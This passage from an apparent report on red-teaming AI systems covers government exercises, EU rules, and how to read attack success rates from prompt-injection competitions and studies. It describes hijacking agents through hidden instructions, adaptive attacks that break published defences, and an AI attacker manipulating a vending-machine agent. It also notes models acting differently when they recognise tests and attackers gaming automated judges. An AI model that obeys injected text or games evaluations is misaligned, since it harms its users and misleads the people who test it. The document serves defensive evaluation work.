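CISA has also rehearsed the response to an attack on an AI system, though only as a discussion. On June 13, 2024, more than 50 AI experts worked through a simulated security incident involving an AI-enabled system in the US government's first such tabletop exercise with the private sector, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry and other governments, organised the exercise.

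CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists an exercise's aims, including examining how companies would respond to a multistage AI incident and what they would tell one another and the government. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA’s JCDC AI Efforts* lists Cisco among the companies and credits the exercise with making the playbook more practical.

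CISA has published little about what went wrong in the discussions. In *Thoughts*, Lucas praised the first exercise and wanted more, but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. Lucas argued that organisers should first work out what information each participant lacks, because that would show what each would gain by taking part.

The finished playbook, published in January 2025, partly addresses this. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes a checklist for anyone reporting an incident. The checklist covers the model's name, version and source, any agent platforms in use, and the outside systems the model could reach directly. It also covers the adversarial prompt, the model's response, and the remedy, such as returning to an earlier model. A company that hadn't recorded its prompts and model versions before the attack would struggle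 to complete the checklist.

Reporting under the playbook is voluntary. The playbook excludes fairness, ethics and AI safety, which it defines as risks to life, health, property or the environment. This could be awkward in practice, because if someone tampered with a medical assistant, the tampering would be in scope but the danger to patients would not. Some of the legal protection for companies that share information comes from a 2015 law, which Congress let lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed only temporarily.

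The programme appears to have stalled. In September 2025, CISA's page still listed only the two exercises and described the playbook as a future project, although it had been published eight months earlier. Alger (2026), in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, reports that the agency is rolling back services for critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the cuts affect the AI exercises.

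### What European rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms selected by supervisors to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. "Threat-led" means that the testers base their scenarios on intelligence about the attackers likely to target that firm. They attack live systems that support the firm's critical or important functions.

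The detailed rules combine two of the formats described above, so the defenders' response is part of the required result. The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks without the defenders' knowledge, and the two sides then hold a purple-team exercise. If the attackers get stuck, the few people who know about the test can give them a "leg-up", much as Organisation B's staff did.

DORA has no separate test for AI, but its tests could cover a model that helps a bank approve payments or detect fraud. No DORA test aimed at an AI deployment is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has taken place, because firms and supervisors keep the results confidential.

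The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and to adequately protect both the models and the infrastructure they run on. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its security goal covers insiders and non-state outside attackers, which roughly corresponds to RAND's first three tiers. Its recommended measures include regular security red teaming, outside reviews where a developer lacks the expertise, and a team that monitors and responds to intrusion alerts.

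The code specifies the exercise less exactly than DORA does. It sets no minimum length for an attack, no requirement to keep the defenders uninformed and no target for time to detect. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, but that period starts only when they become aware of the breach. A developer with poor detection could therefore report a theft months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

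The code already applies to AI developers' models and infrastructure, while DORA has not visibly been applied to AI systems in the same way. The AI Office's security questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the same legal duties. But no developer has published results from a security exercise under the code that show how quickly its defenders noticed an attack. The code also doesn't cover companies that only use a rented model. Neither set of rules would require Northmoor to run an exercise like the one in the timeline, even if it connected its chatbot to every personnel file it holds.

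## Scoring the results against realistic attackers

Time to detect measures how well the defenders perform. Testers usually measure the attackers by the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or scenarios that succeed. Suppose Northmoor's red team sends the chatbot all 500 messages that the planning sheet allows, and one gets it to reveal the fictional record's reference number. The success rate is 0.2% by attempts and 100% by scenarios, because the test had only one scenario. Both rates are correct, though the chatbot's supplier might quote the first and a worried head of personnel the second.

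### What the agent competitions counted

Large exercises show the same gap. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the testing company Gray Swan and the UK's AISI ran a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the 44 simulated deployments, which ran on 22 models. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (about 3.4%) got an agent to break its rules. The organisers' main measure divides successes by user sessions instead, which gives 12.7%. Participants eventually produced every behaviour the organisers tested in every model, so the success rate by behaviour was 100%.

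The attack's source also made a large difference. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as documents or logs, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants typed into the chat.

A successor competition in late 2025 made success harder. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and also concealed it in its final answer to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, and 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the least vulnerable. They succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and against Opus in 13. Gemini's success rate for attackers was therefore 17 times Opus's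 when measured by attempt, but less than three times when measured by scenario.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's answer, and request a verdict only if the attack seemed to have worked. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that such contests simulate real attackers better than fixed tests do, because participants keep looking for new attacks. CAISI helped analyse the data. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, as well as a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies run them.

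### The effect of persistence

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all of them fail. At 2% per attempt, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 87% of the time. The last column of this table uses Northmoor's limit of 500 messages:

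| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's answer can be too high or too low. It is too high when an attacker keeps repeating something that the target reliably resists. In tests from January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* measured how often an agent carried out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%.

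The average concealed large differences between the tasks. In a hypothetical set of five tasks, if attempts succeeded about 71% of the time on four and never on the fifth, however many were made, the average success rate would be the same 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25.

The formula gives too low an answer when attackers learn. In the late 2025 competition, successes against several models became more frequent at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found attacks they could reuse. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, at least half of those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model. By comparison, only 0.5% to 1.3% of all attempts on the Claude models had succeeded. Someone who already has a working attack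 therefore has a much better chance of success than the average attempt.

That average covers participants with very different skills. Four of the five attack families that carried over best to new scenarios each came from a single participant. A company that hires one tester at random may get someone who would have found nothing, while a real attacker may be among the best or have bought an attack from someone who is.

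Defenders can limit the number of attempts by detecting them. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of setting off an alert that ends the attack. Even an attacker who never gave up would succeed only about 29% of the time, because an alert would usually come first. Nobody was monitoring for attacks in the competitions.

### What a clean result proves

If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit for any test without a success, so bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

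A success rate of just under 1% may still be too high. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 attempts are a fair sample of the attacks that matter. Suppose the red team sent ten messages in each of 30 scenarios. If messages in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the team has closer to 30 independent results than 300. Even if those 30 scenarios were a random sample, nearly one scenario in ten could still be vulnerable. The limit also covers only the kind of attack the team used. If the team replayed 300 attacks from last year, the limit doesn't apply to newer ones.

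### Attackers who study the defence

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested how much difference this makes against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from ETH Zurich that covers office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. In each scenario, CAISI used a prompt injection to try to divert the agent from a legitimate task.

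The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks. When they tried these attacks on office tasks they had set aside, the success rate was 81%. A buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have greatly underestimated how easily the agent could be hijacked. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know exactly where an agent works.

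CAISI recommends reporting results for each malicious task separately, because an average gives every task equal weight even though some do far more damage than others. The mildest of its five tasks was sending a harmless email to a stranger. Stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom rarely worked but would have been among the most damaging. Getting the agent to run an untrusted program often worked and could have led to many further attacks.

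The most extensive test of adaptive attackers came in October 2025 from a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its safety rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For example, a fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, while the adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

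The group also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in 100%. But a case counted as a human success if any participant managed it, so the 100% doesn't show that a typical person would beat the automated search.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results are a good reason to distrust a near-zero success rate from a fixed set of attacks. But Northmoor can't infer from them how likely an aggrieved employee with ordinary skills is to succeed in ten working days.

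A weak attacker can make the same defence look much better. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta SecAlign on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the most effective attack succeeded in only 12.5% of tasks. But the attacking software used a model with just 4 billion parameters, and it succeeded in only 17.5% of tasks with no defence in place. The two studies used different set-ups, so the attacker's strength may not explain the whole difference between their results. A report on a defence should at least include the success rate without it, so that readers can tell how strong the attacker was.

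### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a model that OpenAI trained to act as an adaptive attacker. The paper assumes that an attacker can change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few unprivileged files, such as downloaded market reports, but not the files that hold the agent's own instructions. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack, and can try the attack on the target model a limited number of times.

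This is close to the position of someone who has written one web page or email that an agent will read. But after a trial, GPT-Red can sometimes access everything the target did, and often the probabilities the target assigned to its words, while a stranger who sent Northmoor a CV would have access to neither.

GPT-Red learned by training against several defending models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. The training used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of one of its main models.

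OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on tasks outside its training:

- In scenarios from the late 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded more often than the human participants had. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target.
- On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-Red got further on the hard ones.
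- GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

Wallace and colleagues caution that these results don't show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may think of kinds of attack that it would not try.

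OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red then succeeded against GPT-5.6 in less than 4% of attempts, and earlier models had done progressively worse. The 4% figure probably overstates the risk in one respect, because OpenAI tested the model without the other protections in its products. But GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker that OpenAI used to test it, so the figure may also understate the risk from someone who attacks in a different way.

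Other tests of GPT-5.6 produced very different figures. OpenAI kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some entire task types out of the training. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted attacks between just over 50% and 89% of the time, depending on the test. It resisted every human attack replayed from the 2025 competition, but those attacks were old and could not adapt to it.

### Developers' published figures

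OpenAI updated the system card for GPT-5.6, the document that reports its safety tests, on August 3, 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks by GPT-Red, in which the attacker is the user, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, one of three versions of the model. Indirect attacks, hidden in material that the agent reads, were far more successful:

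| Version of GPT-5.6 | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% |
| Terra | 3.32% |
| Luna | 2.94% |

These figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The true figure could well be lower because the 3.77%, like CAISI's 57%, is an average over easy and hard environments. A developer could settle this by publishing the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts in each environment.

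Few developers have done anything similar. VentureBeat's early 2026 comparison of three developers found that only one had reported how attack success rates changed between 1 and 200 attempts. VentureBeat also cites a test by the AI testing company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over several turns of conversation.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for resistance to prompt injection, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes an improvement against indirect attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning concerns alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it applies equally to a prompt injection test that finds no failures.

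### Why counting successes misleads

Developers often train a model on the attacks that a red team has found. A November 2026 study by He and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more attacks is more useful for this training. The researchers ran two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 simulated tasks. They trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then attacked both copies on 40 new tasks, using three methods that were not used in the training.

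| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks found | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Training tasks in which the tool succeeded at least once | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| New tasks hijacked after training, by the most effective of the three methods | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The tool that found more attacks thus produced the weaker defence, but the test is small. The last row compares 19 tasks with 11, out of only 40, and the 95% confidence ranges overlap, at roughly 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B by a different method, PISmith's attacks produced the better defence by one task. On an 8-billion-parameter model, PISmith's attacks produced the worse defence under both training methods, but by only one and two tasks.

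Larger collections don't necessarily make worse training material either, so the number of attacks is a poor guide to their value. He and colleagues' own tool, PIPETTE, found 8,299 working attacks, the most of the three, and training on them gave the best defence. Under the training method in the table, attackers hijacked the resulting model in 20% of the new tasks.

This is probably because PISmith and RL-Hammer mostly reworded a few successful ideas. To test this, He and colleagues measured how well the ideas in each collection accounted for attacks from an outside set, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's eventually reached about 0.60. Variety may not be the only cause, because a language model assigned the ratings and the collections also differed in size and sampling method.

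*AutoPI* (2026) similarly argues that evaluations should consider how many kinds of attack a red team covers, as well as its success rate. The same applies to a report on a single deployment. If 200 differently worded questions at Northmoor all succeed because of one wrong permission, the red team has found one fault. Correcting it might stop all 200, but a second fault that the team found only once might be more dangerous.

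A defense can also lower the attack success rate by making the agent less useful, since an agent that refuses every task can't be hijacked. Under one fixed attack on Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that a filter called PromptGuard let only 0.24% of attacks succeed, but the agent completed just 16% of users' tasks. The model trained with PIPETTE let 1.43% succeed and completed 58%. Most owners would accept the higher attack rate for an assistant that completes more tasks. PromptGuard's low rate also may not hold against a determined attacker, because Nasr and colleagues got past it more than 90% of the time.

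### Where testers and real attackers differ

Testers often know more than a real attacker would. Participants in the late 2025 competition could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would first have to find out, for instance, which tools the agent had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound. The bound applies only to single-turn attacks, because participants could not continue the conversation after the agent replied. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, which may have made some easier to fool.

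An automated attack by Nasr and colleagues got past a defence called MELON 76% of the time without details of how it worked, and 95% of the time with them. Keeping those details secret would have gained the defence's owner very little.

Testers are weaker than real attackers in other respects. The late 2025 competition lasted three weeks, while the EchoLeak researchers spent about three months studying Copilot. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes what AI agents can do in tests, so a score from a run with a low limit may understate the threat from an attacker who can afford more. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker who could refine an attack from one trial to the next succeeded more often than one who made the same number of separate attempts.

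Automated judges introduce a different kind of error, which matters most when successes are rare. Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts, 50 of which work, and a judge correctly labels all 50 but also counts 1% of the failures as successes. The team would report about 150 successes, two-thirds of them false, and a success rate of 1.5% instead of 0.5%. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, the judge counted one of the replayed human attacks on GPT-5.6 as a success, but a person checked the result and found that the judge was wrong.

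Judges can also miss real successes, and an attacking model can learn to satisfy the judge without achieving the attack's goal. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the late 2025 competition, ordinary software checked in most scenarios whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model decided whether the final answer concealed it. Northmoor's planted reference number avoids these judging errors.

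The target may also behave differently because it suspects a test. A model that becomes more careful when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is, as may have happened when Anthropic's newer models acted harmfully in surroundings they had identified as simulated. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advises readers to consider the model's clean results together with the findings on whether it recognises tests. Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic documents and ordinary requests, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue.

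These differences don't cancel out, and no formula converts a test score into the chance of a real breach. That chance also depends on how often attackers try, which a test can't measure. ATLAS's maturity labels do show, however, which techniques real attackers have used.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect the systems, people and organisations around them. In their view, red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, so testing something a company has already built misses much of its purpose. They also say a red team should not aim for as many clever successes as possible.

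They propose two levels of red teaming, one for the model and one for the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for example, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and who might misuse the result. Policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the system's field would take part alongside engineers.

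Much of the other research supports their diagnosis, including Sinha and colleagues' review of published exercises. Dziemian and colleagues also conclude from their competition that better model training won't be enough, and they call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

Recent exercises address part of the criticism. The competitions gave models realistic tasks and tools, although the tools were simulated. GPT-Red attacked a working vending-machine business, and Gray Swan's bounty covers agents that companies have already deployed. Tests of a model on its own also remain useful for choosing between models, because they produce scores that can be compared, which a discussion about whether Northmoor needs a chatbot can't do.

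The proposal also covers much more than adversarial simulation. Asking whether a project should exist is valuable, but it doesn't require anyone to play an attacker, and a review with so many aims would be hard to score. Companies could discuss that question at the planning stage and commission a simulated attack with a definite goal later.

The criticism is most convincing when an owner treats a model's score as the score of a whole deployment. Northmoor's supplier might truthfully report that indirect attacks on its model succeed 3% of the time. But if the retrieval store has the wrong permissions, an employee who asks an ordinary question about a colleague could see that colleague's disciplinary record on the first attempt, without any attack.
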